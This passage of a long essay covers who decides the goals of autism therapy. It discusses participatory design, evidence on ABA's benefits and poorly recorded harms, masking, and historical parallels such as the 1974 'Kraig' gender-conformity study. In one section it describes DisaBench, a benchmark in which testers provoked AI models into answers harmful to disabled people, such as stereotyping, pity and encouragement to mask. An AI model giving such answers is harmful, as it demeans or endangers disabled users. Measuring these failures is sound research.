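| Ownership | Change the purpose or close the project | Only what the owners hire it to do | Citizen control |

A veto does not let participants add good goals. Those who used it to reject eye contact as a goal could not make the company build a tool for finding quiet workplaces instead.

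Buying a product does not give families ownership in this sense. *What Happens When a Kid's Robot Best Friend Dies?* (Rowlands, 2026) summarizes Sara Harrison's reporting on Moxie, a companion robot that some autistic children became attached to. In 2024 its maker, Embodied, announced that it would shut down, and it could no longer pay for the servers the robots depended on. "My autistic child is devastated", one parent wrote. Families had no control over the service that made their robots work. If Embodied had given them a share in the early decisions, they might have demanded a plan for a shutdown.

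Arnstein's ladder measures how much power people gain, but not whether the right people gain it. If ten autistic adults with office jobs owned a company that made robots for nonspeaking preschoolers, the company would be on the top rung, and the preschoolers would still have no say.

### DisaBench and the limits of agreement

DisaBench is a benchmark, or standard set of tests, for harms that AI models cause to disabled people. Its three authors, who work at Microsoft, gave disabled people a veto over an important part of the design, then measured how much disabled raters agreed about the results.

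The project began with testers trying to provoke failures in several AI models. The team then held five hour-long online workshops with more than 100 disabled people, who described problems they had met when using AI. In five further working sessions, contributors turned these reports into 12 categories of harm. These include physical danger, stereotyping, pity or glorification, "erasure" (ignoring a disability when it is relevant), and advice that harms a person's identity, such as encouragement to mask.

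Disabled contributors could veto any category they did not recognize as meaningful, however easy it was to measure. But a category also had to be observable in the models' answers, so contributors could not keep a category for a harm that testers could not observe there. For instance, a test of single answers would probably miss the harm from a year of relying on a chatbot for company. Only the contributors in the working sessions seem to have had the veto, and the paper does not report how many of the 100 workshop participants were among them.

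The team then wrote 175 prompts. Of these, 81 were ordinary questions and 94 were attempts to provoke a harmful answer. Three models answered every prompt, which produced 525 responses. Four people with experience of disability rated the responses, two for each response, without knowing which model had written it.

About one in seven responses to the ordinary questions was harmful. The models were Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4, which are now well behind the best systems, so the rates may differ for current chatbots. The results on disagreement should stay valid for longer because they concern the raters.

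The two raters disagreed about 143 of the 525 responses, or 27.2%. Raw disagreement can be misleading, however, because two people will sometimes give the same label by luck. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters each label a random 20% of responses harmful. They would both choose "harmful" 4% of the time and "safe" 64% of the time, so they would agree on 68% of responses. If two real raters who also each labeled 20% harmful agreed on 71%, their kappa would be 0.03 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.09.

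In DisaBench, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.09 for pity and 0.18 for erasure, compared with an overall average of 0.31. The raters probably agreed on at least two-thirds of the pity responses, since the most disputed categories had a dispute rate of 33%, but they would have agreed almost as often by chance. The exact figure for pity is also unreliable because it is based on only 33 responses to 11 prompts.

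Harm to identity, which includes advice to mask, was one of the two most disputed categories. Disabled raters who specialized in AI testing or accessibility disagreed on a third of the responses in it. A company that promised never to encourage masking would have the same difficulty deciding which answers broke its promise.

Kim and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real differences among disabled people rather than to vague instructions, noting that the same instructions produced much better agreement about physical harm and stereotyping. Their explanation is plausible, but instructions that are clear about physical harm can still be unclear about pity. The raters ranked the categories of harm in almost exactly the same order of seriousness, but disagreed about whether a particular answer was an example of one.

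Involving disabled people showed where the disagreement was but did not resolve it. A developer who uses DisaBench can fix the hot-pan answer without much debate, but should expect disabled users to disagree about what counts as pity. This is useful to know, and a team with no disabled members could easily have missed it.

The team had begun by giving disabled people a veto, but it had a fifth rater, who had experience in testing AI but not of living with a disability, choose a single label for each disputed response. This person labeled 57 of the disputed responses harmful and 86 safe. The original raters had agreed that about 67 responses were harmful, so the fifth rater supplied 57 of the final 124 harmful labels, or 46%. Kim and colleagues report that the fifth rater flagged fewer subtle harms than raters whose own experience matched the category, and they recommend using several adjudicators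 in future. They could also have kept both labels and reported the split, or used a voting or weighting rule, though someone would have had to choose the rule.

### Participation as cover

Critics of participation worry that it can make a decision look fair without changing it. A company could hold a workshop, publicize it, and then build what it had already planned. Rizvi reports that autistic scholars call it "tokenism" when research teams include autistic people but give them no power to decide anything.

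Twelve organizations made a similar complaint in a joint protest against the US government's autism committee in 2026. *Washington weighs in on autism and employment discrimination* (Lord, 2026) reports that the committee adopted a 330-page plan on August 27, after receiving more than 5,000 comments on a draft released in July. The day before the meeting, 4,100 pages arrived, which would have taken 68 hours to read at one minute a page.

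*Major Autism Organizations Criticize IACC Process* (Pitney, 2026) reprints the organizations' joint statement, which objected to how the committee had approved its strategic plan, not to the plan as a whole. According to the statement, published in *While the IACC Strategic Plan Passed, Our Community Remains Deeply Concerned* (Allred, 2026), staff had time only to look for recurring themes in the comments. Several members relied on AI summaries. When critics raised concerns about the draft, the chair repeatedly pointed to two decades of earlier public input.

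A summary of recurring themes covers what many people said and is likely to leave out what only one person noticed. If one mother had described a dangerous side effect that nobody else mentioned, her comment might have been the most useful one and still not have counted as a theme. People who use AI to summarize user feedback risk the same problem.

The committee's members had a reasonable defense of the plan itself. The chair, Sylvia Fogel, said that earlier plans and research had neglected people with profound autism, and that the committee had set out to correct this (Respaut, 2026, *Kennedy advisers propose doubling US autism spending on care, family support*). About a third of the members are parents of profoundly autistic children. The draft proposed raising annual federal spending on autism from $390.4 million to $747.4 million, and its priorities included medical care, housing and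 aging.

These parents are also affected people, and they took a direct part in writing the plan. But Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had chosen all new members. An official who picks the participants can shape the result before discussion begins, and Arnstein's ladder does not account for this kind of power. A plan can also be good for many autistic people even if the views of the thousands who commented were not seriously considered.

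The organizations asked the committee to analyze all the comments and revisit the plan. On September 18, Kennedy replaced Fogel with John Gaitanis, a federal official (Aboulenein, 2026, *Exclusive-Kennedy names new chair for US autism advisory panel*). A health department spokesperson said that a federal chair would help carry out the plan. Kennedy praised the committee's recommendations, according to people who knew about the meeting. The recommendations are not binding, so even the committee's members only advise the government.

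Because participation can be abused, it is worth checking what it changed. Before making a final decision, a developer could publish what participants asked for, what it changed as a result, and why it rejected the rest. Readers could then judge how much power the participants had. Changes only to colors and button sizes would suggest that they had little.

### Unpaid work and unrepresentative participants

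Participation can also burden the people it is supposed to help. An autistic woman who has spent years explaining herself to doctors and employers may not want to explain herself to a software company too. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) argue in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* that it is unfair to expect disabled people to keep correcting other people's language, even for pay.

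Developers can start by paying contributors. Smith and colleagues paid $4.50 for a survey that took about 18 minutes, or $15 an hour, and paid bonuses to people who needed longer, such as some users of assistive technology. Hundt and colleagues recommend offering autistic contributors authorship as well. Developers can also reduce contributors' work by reusing what people have already told them, which is an advantage of a public benchmark.

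AI might take over some of the work too. Smith and colleagues had disabled people mark and explain prejudiced language in short stories, then asked more than 100 others to compare these notes with notes by GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The second group agreed equally with both sets. They significantly preferred the AI notes, mainly for their consistency and accessible style, but valued the human notes for their emotional depth and cultural knowledge.

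This result supports using AI for a first check of a document, but it does not show that AI could replace participants in deciding what a product is for. Readers can prefer a clear explanation without wanting its author to make decisions for them. Even if AI could imitate disabled people's opinions perfectly, it would supply only their knowledge, and they would still have a claim to a say in the decision.

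The people who take part often differ from the people a system will affect. DisaBench recruited its workshop participants through a network for disabled employees, which leaves out people whose disabilities keep them from working. Smith and colleagues required their first group to have a bachelor's degree and some training in disability or diversity. Both choices make it easier to get detailed answers, but they exclude many of the people who were also missing from the surveys of therapy goals.

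No panel can represent every autistic person, and waiting for a perfect one would leave every decision with the developers. Developers can recruit people suited to the particular product. A company designing a communication app for nonspeaking children should work with nonspeaking adults, parents and speech therapists, and should watch how children use early versions. A child who keeps pushing the tablet away can influence the design if someone records it and has the power to act on it. Hundt and colleagues recommend recording assent and withdrawals in every study. The company should also state who was missing, so that nobody assumes a few articulate adults spoke for all autistic people.

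### The option of not building

Participants often join a project after someone else has set its purpose. Suppose a university wins a grant for a robot that improves eye contact, then invites autistic adults to a workshop. They can make the robot quieter and its lessons shorter. If they object to teaching eye contact at all, the researchers may truthfully reply that the grant pays for nothing else. In the robot papers Rizvi analyzed, even this kind of invitation seems to have usually come too late or not at all.

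The remedy is to involve the people affected before anyone writes the grant application, and to accept that the project may be stopped. Hundt and colleagues praise a 2020 project by Begel and colleagues on AI that recognizes emotions, because the researchers ended the experiment after autistic people gave negative feedback. Hundt's team also wrote a satirical proposal for a robot to treat "Neurotypical Spectrum Disorder", whose symptoms include a repetitive need for small talk, and canceled the project because non-autistic readers might find it hurtful. They invited designers of autism robots to consider canceling theirs.

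In November 2026, the Canadian self-advocacy group Autistics for Autistics (A4A) rejected AI companions in autism therapy as a class, giving the reason that "People need people." A4A Ontario's *Canada’s Autistic Self-advocacy Organization Opposes AI Chatbots (Agents) in Autism Therapy* (2026) describes sessions in which an AI toy plays with a child as young as three while the human therapist watches on monitors in another room. The group's board argues that this destroys the human connection autistic children need most, and that therapy centers do it only to save money.

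The statement contains no data on how children fare with these products and no evidence that saving money is the only motive. Rowlands mentions research suggesting that companion robots can help children practice social skills, and points out that robots stay patient when tired parents and therapists sometimes cannot. The comparison also depends on what the child would otherwise get. Replacing a good therapist with a toy is a loss, but a child on a two-year waiting list does not have a therapist yet. Hundt and colleagues sensibly recommend testing robots against alternatives that do not use one.

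Even so, A4A raised the question of whether the product should exist, which a design workshop can easily leave out. Its objection would also remain if the toy became better at its job, because a more charming toy might keep a lonely child away from other children for longer.

A4A's refusal should carry more weight for young children than for adults. An autistic adult can try an AI coach and delete it, and an organization that dislikes such coaches has no good claim to decide for that person. A three-year-old cannot choose the toy or understand what it replaces, so opposition from people who were once autistic children is a serious reason to demand better evidence before selling it. Parents and other autistic adults may still disagree with A4A.

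Developers could make refusal a real option by writing down, before the first workshop, what response would end the project. For the imaginary eye-contact robot, they might commit to stopping if most of the autistic adults they consult reject the goal, or if children repeatedly leave the sessions when free to do something else. If no response could end the project, the workshop might still improve the robot, but the developers should not tell participants that they are helping to decide whether to build it.

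## What is known about benefit and harm

Researchers have run hundreds of studies on the benefits of autism therapies, mostly with young children, but few of those studies tracked harm.

### Whether therapy meets its own objectives

Sandbank, Bottema-Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Project AIM*, combined results from 6,240 young autistic children in 130 separate samples. The team's update, *Autism intervention meta-analysis of early childhood studies (Project AIM)* (2023), covered 252 studies and 13,304 children. Both reviews express results as an effect size called Hedges' g, which is roughly:

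g = (average score of treated children − average score of comparison children) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary. On an IQ test with a standard deviation of 15, an effect of 0.3 standard deviations would be 4.5 points.

In the 2020 review, traditional behavioral therapy, which includes discrete trials, had effect sizes of 0.24 to 0.46 on all seven kinds of outcome with enough data, including language and everyday skills. But fewer than a third of the 27 behavioral studies assigned children to groups at random. Without random assignment, the treated children may have had milder difficulties or parents with more free time, and might have done better anyway. When Sandbank and colleagues kept only the randomized studies, too few were left to estimate the effect of traditional behavioral therapy on any outcome.

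Parents and teachers supplied about 60% of the outcomes in the behavioral studies, and they almost always knew which children had received the therapy. A mother who has rearranged her life around a program has a motive to see progress. Sandbank and colleagues cite a simulated trial in which this bias appeared even though nobody received treatment.

The 2023 update drew on more randomized trials. The table lists every statistically significant effect the team found in them, and whether the effect remained as the team applied stricter filters. A dash means the effect was no longer significant or too few studies remained to estimate it. "Play-based" refers to the naturalistic behavioral methods, and "developmental" to therapies that follow the child's lead and try to improve how adult and child interact.

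| Therapy and outcome | Randomized trials | Without parent or teacher reports | Also without a high risk of biased assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional behavioral: social-emotional or challenging behavior | 0.58 | – | – |
| Developmental: social communication | 0.28 | 0.31 | – |
| Play-based: social communication | 0.35 | 0.36 | – |
| Play-based: diagnostic features of autism | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
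| Play-based: everyday skills | 0.23 | – | – |
| Play-based: play | 0.19 | – | – |
| Play-based: language | 0.16 | – | – |
| Technology-based: social communication | 0.33 | – | – |
| Technology-based: social-emotional or challenging behavior | 0.57 | – | – |

Traditional behavioral therapy has the largest effect, 0.58, but the plausible range runs from 0.11, which a family might not notice, to 1.06, which would be dramatic. The estimate also depends on reports from parents and teachers. They are well placed to know whether a child hits his sister less often, but nobody can tell how much of the reported improvement reflects their hope that the therapy worked.

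Wishful reporting cannot explain the effect of play-based therapy on social communication, because the effect hardly changed when the team removed those reports. It lost statistical significance only under the last filter, which also excludes play sessions with a parent who knows about the treatment. Such a parent may have become better at getting the child to communicate. If a boy talks more because his father has learned to wait for an answer, the family could reasonably call that a success, but it does not show that the boy would talk more to a stranger.

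Only the effect of play-based interventions on the diagnostic features of autism remained after every filter. The best-supported benefit is therefore on measures of how autistic a child seems, an outcome that many autistic adults reject as a goal. These measures also cover communication difficulties that may frustrate the child, so a better score alone does not show whether the child communicates more easily or only seems less autistic. Sandbank and colleagues' outcome categories include language, sleep and brain imaging, but not quality of life, which autistic adults, parents and professionals all put near the top of their priorities.

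Daniolou, Pandis and Znoj (2022), in *The Efficacy of Early Interventions for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders*, reviewed 33 randomized trials with 2,581 children. Their results were somewhat different, with gains in cognitive ability (0.32), daily living skills (0.35) and motor skills (0.39), but not in language. Reviewers who group therapies and outcomes differently can evidently find different benefits. Both reviews support the claim that early therapy does some good on average, but not a promise that a particular child will catch up with other children.

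### From the lesson to everyday life

Suppose a therapist teaches Mia, a four-year-old, to name five animals on picture cards. She will probably do well if the therapist tests her with the same cards at the same table. Naming a real dog in the park for her grandmother would be more impressive, because the place, the person and the dog were not part of the lessons. It would be even more impressive if her whole vocabulary grew faster over the following year, because the therapist didn't teach her those other words.

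Researchers call an outcome proximal if the therapist taught it directly and distal if it reflects broader development. Across all therapies, Sandbank and colleagues found that effects were 0.17 larger on proximal outcomes than on distal ones. The effect of play-based therapy on language was 0.16, so the choice of test can matter as much as the therapy. Effects were smaller when researchers tested children in a setting unlike that of the therapy.

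In *Ins and Outs of Applied Behavior Analysis (ABA) Intervention*, Esposito, Fadda and colleagues (2025) examined research on teaching autistic children to understand other people's thoughts and feelings. They found that many participants mastered the tasks but had trouble keeping the skills and using them elsewhere. The evidence is thin, since the fifteen studies on interpreting mental states involved a total of only 59 children and adolescents.

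Broader change is possible. Sandbank and colleagues point to PACT, a British program that taught parents to respond more closely to their child's communication. Independent assessors still found improvements in social communication and other features of autism years later, without further therapy. But anyone selling a program should have to show more than test results from its own lessons. If an app teaches emotions with cartoon faces, success is easiest to show by testing children on the same faces.

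### How much therapy children need

Experts have long recommended 25 to 40 hours of therapy a week, partly because of the results Lovaas reported in 1987. *Advances in supporting development in autistic children and youth* (Penner, Zwaigenbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a further Project AIM analysis of 144 studies and 9,038 children that tested this advice. Within each type of therapy, none of three measures predicted how much children gained: the amount of therapy per day, its duration, or the total a child received. The researchers also found no minimum amount needed for therapy to work.

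This analysis compared studies that also differed in their children and tests, so it could miss a benefit of extra hours for some children. Rogers and colleagues (2021) avoided that problem by randomly assigning 87 toddlers to 15 or 25 hours a week of either structured behavioral teaching or a play-based program. After a year, neither the number of hours nor the type of program had made an overall difference to the children's language, nonverbal ability or autism severity.

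The trial did not test schedules of only two or three hours, or of 40. Even so, the trial and the larger analysis together put the burden of proof on whoever prescribes the longest schedules. According to Penner and colleagues, the Project AIM team advises setting each child's hours at a level that helps without crowding out activities at home, at school and in the community.

### The US military's results

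Tricare, the US military's health program, has outcome data from ordinary practice. Since 2014 it has paid for ABA through a trial program that asks providers to submit regular assessments. The Defense Department told Congress in 2019 that 76% of participating children had shown little or no change in symptoms after a year of ABA, and that another 9% had got worse.

The program had no comparison group, so these poor figures don't show whether it helped. An unchanged score could be a real benefit if the children would otherwise have fallen further behind, while even the higher scores are not evidence of benefit if the children would have improved anyway. An ABA provider interviewed in Healthcare Innovation's *How a New Report Could Transform Autism Care for Military Families* recalled a different reason for doubting an early negative report: "we know that ABA is effective", a belief that makes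 it hard to learn anything from bad results.

In an independent review ordered by Congress, *The Comprehensive Autism Care Demonstration* (2025), the National Academies concluded from published research that ABA meets the military's own standard of evidence and should become a basic benefit. A month earlier, defense health officials had told Congress that ABA did not meet that standard, according to Army Times' *Experts debunk DOD claim about autism therapy, demand its availability*. Because the Academies' conclusion is based on published studies, it does not explain why so many military children had shown no change. Gaps in the program's data make that hard to investigate. The National Academies note that assessment rules changed over the years, which affected which scores were available.

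Two senators urged the Pentagon in June 2026 to act on the report. According to Becker's *Senators urge Defense Department to expand autism therapy coverage under Tricare*, the report's recommendations include dropping the periodic assessments and letting providers choose their own evaluation tools. These changes would reduce paperwork and allow measures that suit the child. But each provider would also be choosing how its own work is judged, and results would be hard to compare between providers.

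### How seldom studies record harm

An adverse event is anything bad that happens to a participant during a study, whether or not the treatment caused it. LaPoint, Brito Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing the Quality and Reporting Standards of Autism Intervention Science*, report that only 10% of the 289 reports in the updated Project AIM review mentioned adverse events, and eight described how the researchers had checked for them. The update calls adverse events "possibly common" and concludes that nobody can weigh the benefits of these therapies against the harms.

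One reason for the neglect is a widespread assumption that teaching and play do not carry the risks of medicines, and regulators such as the FDA do not require researchers to test it. Conflicts of interest may contribute too, since many researchers study therapies that they developed or provide. LaPoint and colleagues cite a survey of one year's articles in ABA journals. In three of the six journals that required disclosure, every article studied included a false statement that the researchers had no conflict of interest.

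Members of the Project AIM team wrote in The Transmitter that conversations with Michelle Dawson, an autistic critic of ABA, inspired them to check for both conflicts of interest and adverse events. In an early set of 150 reports, only 11 mentioned adverse events, but 54 gave reasons why children had dropped out. In ten of these the reasons could count as adverse events, in eight more they pointed to harm from the therapy itself, and in another twelve they were too vague to classify. A child who dropped out because the sessions upset her could therefore appear in the results as missing data.

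A common defense of programs against stimming is that reviews of them have not indicated that any participants suffered harm or abuse, as *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention* observes. If the original researchers did not ask about harm, the lack of reported harm is weak evidence that the programs were safe, and equally weak evidence that they were harmful.

Recording harm is not especially difficult. *Using music to assist language learning in autistic children* describes a small trial that tracked "unintended effects", meaning distress beyond what was usual for the child, or a worse quality of life. The researchers asked parents because they knew what was usual for their child. Three sessions ended early because a child became distressed. In a larger British trial of a program for parents and schools, staff recorded adverse events for 11 of 122 treated children and 13 of the 127 who received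 ordinary care. Without the ordinary-care group, readers could easily have blamed the program for the adverse events among treated children.

### The trauma survey and its critics

The most cited evidence of harm is *Evidence of increased PTSD symptoms in autistics exposed to applied behavior analysis* (Kupferstein, 2018), an online survey of 460 people recruited through social media, support groups and similar networks. The respondents were 243 autistic adults, some of them self-diagnosed, and 217 caregivers, who answered about an autistic person aged 1 to 38. Respondents reported which therapies the autistic person had received and what symptoms of post-traumatic stress that person had at the time of the survey.

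Among respondents who had received applied behavior analysis (ABA), 46% met the survey's threshold for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). They were 86% more likely to meet it than respondents who had not received ABA, which implies a rate of about 25% in the comparison group. The increase was 130% for children and 41% for adults.

Leaf, Ross and colleagues, who are behavior analysts, criticized Kupferstein's survey in the same journal. They objected that the questionnaire was unvalidated and contained leading questions, that nobody had confirmed the diagnoses, and that the survey described the therapies incompletely. Chown, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Leaf et al.'s critique of Kupferstein's finding*, conceded that the survey had methodological problems but pointed out that Kupferstein had worked alone and without funding, while a behavior analysts' interest group and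 an anonymous supporter of ABA had paid for the critique. They asked independent researchers to repeat the study with better methods.

The funding is a reason to read the critique carefully, but it does not make the diagnoses more certain. Recruitment is an even bigger problem, because people hurt by therapy may be more likely to answer a survey about therapy and trauma. Parents may also have sought ABA because their child was already in serious distress. Some signs of trauma, such as avoiding people or reacting strongly to noise, are also common in autism, so a caregiver could easily confuse the two.

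Kupferstein predicted that nearly half of autistic children would meet the criteria for PTSD four weeks after starting ABA. Her survey questioned people only once, often years later, so it cannot support a prediction about the fourth week. Her results are a good reason to look for trauma among people who had ABA, but they do not show how common it is or how often the therapy caused it.

### What adults say about the therapy they had

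In Kupferstein's survey, adults' satisfaction with ABA tended to be either extremely low or extremely high. Interviews help explain how the same therapy can leave some people with good memories, others with bad ones, and some with both.

Allen and colleagues summarize interviews by Anderson with autistic adults who had ABA as children. Some valued what they had learned, including everyday skills, recognizing emotions and communicating, which one person called the "gift of speech". They also emphasized lasting harm. They said the treatment felt dehumanizing, damaged their mental health and weakened their sense of control over their own bodies. Some thought their schooling had suffered because ABA took priority.

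*If I don't Do It, I'm Out of Rhythm* likewise reports positive and negative views among adults whose childhood therapies tried to reduce their repetitive behavior. Its title quotes someone who found it harder to focus without the behavior. The writer Sparrow, quoted in *Affirming Neurodiversity within Applied Behavior Analysis*, remembers adults pushing until the tears came, and learning that only complete obedience would end the session. Sparrow reports "emotional scars decades later".

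Researchers can use interviews like these to decide what to measure, but not to estimate how many people had such experiences. None of the outcomes in the Project AIM table would reveal that a child had learned never to refuse an adult. The adults who value their therapy deserve the same attention as those who condemn it. A woman who is grateful that she can speak may also think her therapists were wrong to hold her hands still, and a single satisfaction score would hide both opinions.

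### Masking and mental health

A child who learns to hold still for a reward is practicing one part of masking. If masking damages mental health, a program could harm the child by teaching this behavior successfully.

Several studies have found that autistic people who mask more have worse mental health. Cassidy and colleagues (2018) found more suicidal thoughts and behavior among autistic adults who reported more masking, after allowing for anxiety and depression. Hull and colleagues (2021) surveyed 305 autistic adults and found that those who masked more had more anxiety and depression. However, including masking only slightly improved predictions based on age and autistic traits.

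Esposito and colleagues describe a study of 136 autistic adolescents that did not rely on self-reported masking. All the adolescents did poorly on tests of understanding other people's thoughts, but some still appeared socially skilled to a trained examiner. This group reported more anxiety than those whose difficulties were obvious. They also had higher verbal IQs and better planning and self-control, which presumably helped them work out what to do.

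All these studies are correlational. Masking may exhaust people and make them anxious, but anxious people may also mask more because they fear rejection. Bullying could cause both the masking and the anxiety. The evidence is consistent enough to make masking a plausible source of harm, though nobody knows how much distress would disappear if people stopped masking.

Evidence that therapy causes masking is weaker still. A program that rewards a child for hiding a harmless habit could plausibly teach masking, but masking often develops without any therapy. Many of the autistic adults who describe it were not diagnosed until their twenties, so they probably learned it from classmates, relatives and employers. A therapist who teaches a girl to say "I need a break" may reduce her need to mask. Trials could test therapy's effect on masking by measuring it in treated and untreated children, but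 the usual questionnaires are for people old enough to describe their own efforts, and most trials enroll preschoolers.

### How the measure can decide the verdict

Suppose that Leo and Max, two imaginary eight-year-olds, attend the same program for a year.

| | Leo before | Leo after | Max before | Max after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-flapping per hour in class | 20 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Examiner's autism score (higher means more autistic behavior) | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
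| Meltdowns at home per week | 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Leo has learned to ask to leave a noisy room, so he is calmer and flaps less. Max has learned to keep his hands still to earn tokens, and he hides his distress until he gets home. In a trial that measured flapping or the examiner's score, both boys would count as equal successes. This danger is behind Ne'eman's objection to rewarding "passing". Counting meltdowns would reveal the difference, but only if the researchers looked at each boy, because the average across the two rises from 3 to 3.5 a week, which a reader could take for no real change.

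Max's case also shows a drawback of the filters in the Project AIM reviews. Removing parents' reports makes the evidence of benefit more trustworthy, because parents know whether their child had the therapy. But an independent examiner sees Max for perhaps an hour, when he is most likely to be masking, while his parents see him every evening. A trial needs both kinds of evidence. For example, if the family agrees, researchers who do not know which group a child is in could score recordings of ordinary evenings at home.

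The choice of measure matters just as much in adulthood. Penner and colleagues describe a British study that followed autistic children to age 23. Only 5% lived independently and 36% had ordinary paid jobs, so most had done badly by researchers' traditional standards. But they rated their own quality of life close to the national average, except for social relationships. Childhood IQ, autistic traits and everyday skills predicted work, education and living arrangements, but not mental health or friendships. A program could therefore raise children's IQ and everyday skills, and lower their autism scores, without making them happier at 23.

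### A study that would settle more

A better study would begin with families who had already chosen an ABA program, and would assign their children at random to one of three versions:

- **Usual program:** the provider's normal hours and goals.
- **Same hours, different goals:** the same methods and schedule, but no goals that target harmless autistic traits.
- **Fewer hours:** the changed goals, with a few hours of therapy a week plus help for parents and teachers.

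Comparing the usual program with one that differs only in its goals would isolate the effect of normalization, which existing trials rarely do. Comparing the long and short schedules would show what the extra hours add. No child would receive a normalization goal because of the study, since the families would already have signed up for the usual program. Some advocates would still object to continuing that program for anyone, so the researchers should agree in advance on how much harm would stop it early.

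Autistic people, including some who do not speak, would choose the main outcomes with parents before the first child enrolled. These outcomes would probably include safety, friendships, quality of life, and communication by any means. Researchers could still record autism scores, but a lower score would not count as a success. The researchers should publish the outcomes and the planned analysis in advance, as LaPoint and colleagues recommend, so that nobody can later promote whichever result looks best.

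Staff would record harms in the same way in every group, from the first week. They would note distress, poor sleep, refusals, signs of masking, missed school, and the reason for every withdrawal. People with no stake in ABA should assess the children without knowing which group each child is in. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention* defends the profession, but it similarly calls for research on long-term harm in which neither the evaluators nor the authors are behavior analysts.

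To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of people with trauma symptoms from 25% to 35%, the study would need about 330 people in each group at the end. If a third dropped out, it would have to start with nearly 500 per group. The average study in the 2023 update had about 53 participants in total.

It would also be slow, because a three-year-old who enrolled in 2027 would not turn 23 until 2047. Researchers could get a partial answer much sooner by tracing as many people as possible from the complete client lists of old ABA programs and comparing them with similar autistic adults who never had the therapy. Without random assignment, they could not be sure what had caused any difference. But starting from complete lists would avoid the main weakness of Kupferstein's survey, because the researchers would know how many former clients had not replied.

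## How similar disputes over sexuality, deafness and health were handled

Better trials of autism therapy would take years, but disputes over what counts as improvement have gone on for decades in other fields, and positions in some of them have changed considerably. Four useful comparisons are the disputes over sexuality and gender conduct, deafness, short stature, and the ratings that health systems use to decide which treatments to buy. For each, it helps to ask who first defined improvement, who objected, what changed the position, who decides now, and how the case differs from autism.

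### The boy called Kraig

The closest precedent is a study that Ivar Lovaas himself published in 1974 with his doctoral student George Rekers. Its subject was a four-year-old boy, "Kraig", who dressed in women's clothes and preferred toys meant for girls. *The weight of harm* (Johnson, 2022) reconstructs the case from the study, Rekers's dissertation and later interviews with the family.

In the clinic, the researchers prompted the boy's mother to praise him when he played with "masculine" toys and to ignore him when he played with "feminine" ones. If he had a tantrum, they reassured her that she was doing the right thing. At home he earned blue tokens for helpful behavior such as washing his hands. He got red tokens at first for tantrums and disobedience, and later for feminine behavior. A red token could lead to a lost point, a time-out or a spanking from his father.

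Rekers and Lovaas gave four reasons for the treatment: feminine boys faced ridicule and isolation, they often became unhappy adults, early treatment might be the only way to prevent "sexual deviance" later, and the boy's conduct upset his parents. Some behavior analysts still use the first reason to justify making autistic children less conspicuous.

By the study's own measures, the treatment mostly worked, but the boy's new masculine play did not carry over to when he was alone. The researchers wondered whether he was "going underground" when adults were present, which people would now call masking, but they still treated the case as grounds for optimism.

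Other behavior analysts soon objected, in two critiques that the journal received in 1975 and published in 1977. In one, a group that included Donald Baer, a founder of ABA, argued that social pressure against a behavior does not make it a deviancy that needs treatment. In the other, quoted in *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events*, Robin Winkler asked whether therapists owe first allegiance to the client (here, in effect, the parents), their own values or prevailing social norms. Rekers answered that parents could legitimately ask a therapist to prevent homosexuality on moral grounds, even if their son would have grown up contented. He did not consider the child's lack of choice an ethical problem in itself.

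The boy, whose real name was Kirk Murphy, died by suicide in 2003, at 38. His sister told CNN that he was gay. EDGE Media Network's *Did 'Cure' for 'Feminine Boy' Lead to Suicide of 38-Year-Old Man?* quotes CNN's finding that a book Rekers co-wrote in 2009 still cited the case as a success. When CNN told Rekers of the death, he replied that nothing showed the treatment had caused it, and that two independent psychologists had found the boy better adjusted after the treatment. The psychologists had seen him at 15, according to the blog Box Turtle Bulletin (2011).

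Rekers was right that one death cannot establish a cause, but a checkup at 15 is also poor evidence of benefit, since a teenager who had learned to hide his feelings from adults would probably have done well at it. Even the basic facts of the treatment are in dispute. In a passage reproduced by Box Turtle Bulletin, Rekers counted six "swats" in ten months, but Kirk's brother remembered severe bruising, and his mother said it would be abuse today. A research assistant visited for 45 minutes at least three times a week for four months, and could easily have missed what happened the rest of the time.

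In 2020 the journal published an expression of concern but declined to retract the study. Its editors said that the work would be unethical today, but that the evidence did not clearly show it had broken the standards of its time. They pointed to the study's federal funding and to the psychiatric manual, which had treated both homosexuality and gender nonconformity as disorders. Johnson replies that the government also funded the Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated, and that psychiatrists had removed homosexuality from the manual before the study appeared. His best evidence is Baer's critique, because Baer had helped to write the standards of the time. The two sides agree about the treatment itself, and their dispute over retraction is about what people should have known in 1974. *Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity (SOGI)*, a recent tutorial for behavior analysts,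 describes attempts to change a person's orientation or gender identity as harmful and widely considered unethical.

### How psychiatrists gave up the diagnosis

Psychiatrists defined improvement for gay people as becoming heterosexual. The American Psychiatric Association's first diagnostic manual, in 1952, classed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance", and the second, in 1968, as a "sexual deviation". Gay activists began disrupting the association's conventions in 1970. They shouted "torture" during one talk on aversive conditioning.

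*The removal of pluto from the class of planets and homosexuality* points out that no single discovery settled the matter. The protests forced a debate in which older findings finally counted. Alfred Kinsey's surveys had reported homosexual activity in 37% of men, too many for a rare illness. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker had given personality tests to 30 gay men and 30 heterosexual men, none of them in treatment, and expert judges could not tell from the results which men were gay. Most psychiatrists had based their views on patients, who had sought help because they were unhappy.

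The association's committee also had to decide what counted as a mental disorder. According to *Sexual orientation and gender identity*, it concluded that disorders regularly cause distress or are associated with a general impairment in social functioning, and that homosexuality by itself meets neither criterion. The board voted to remove the diagnosis on December 15, 1973. Psychoanalysts demanded a referendum, and 58% of about 10,000 voting members upheld the decision.

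Whether homosexuality belonged in the DSM depended partly on how to define a disorder, which no experiment could settle. Critics have long complained that psychiatrists decided a scientific question by voting when they removed it, but the original listing had no better scientific basis. *Out of DSM* (Drescher, 2015) describes the removal as the result of comparing theories that treated homosexuality as an illness with theories that treated it as normal.

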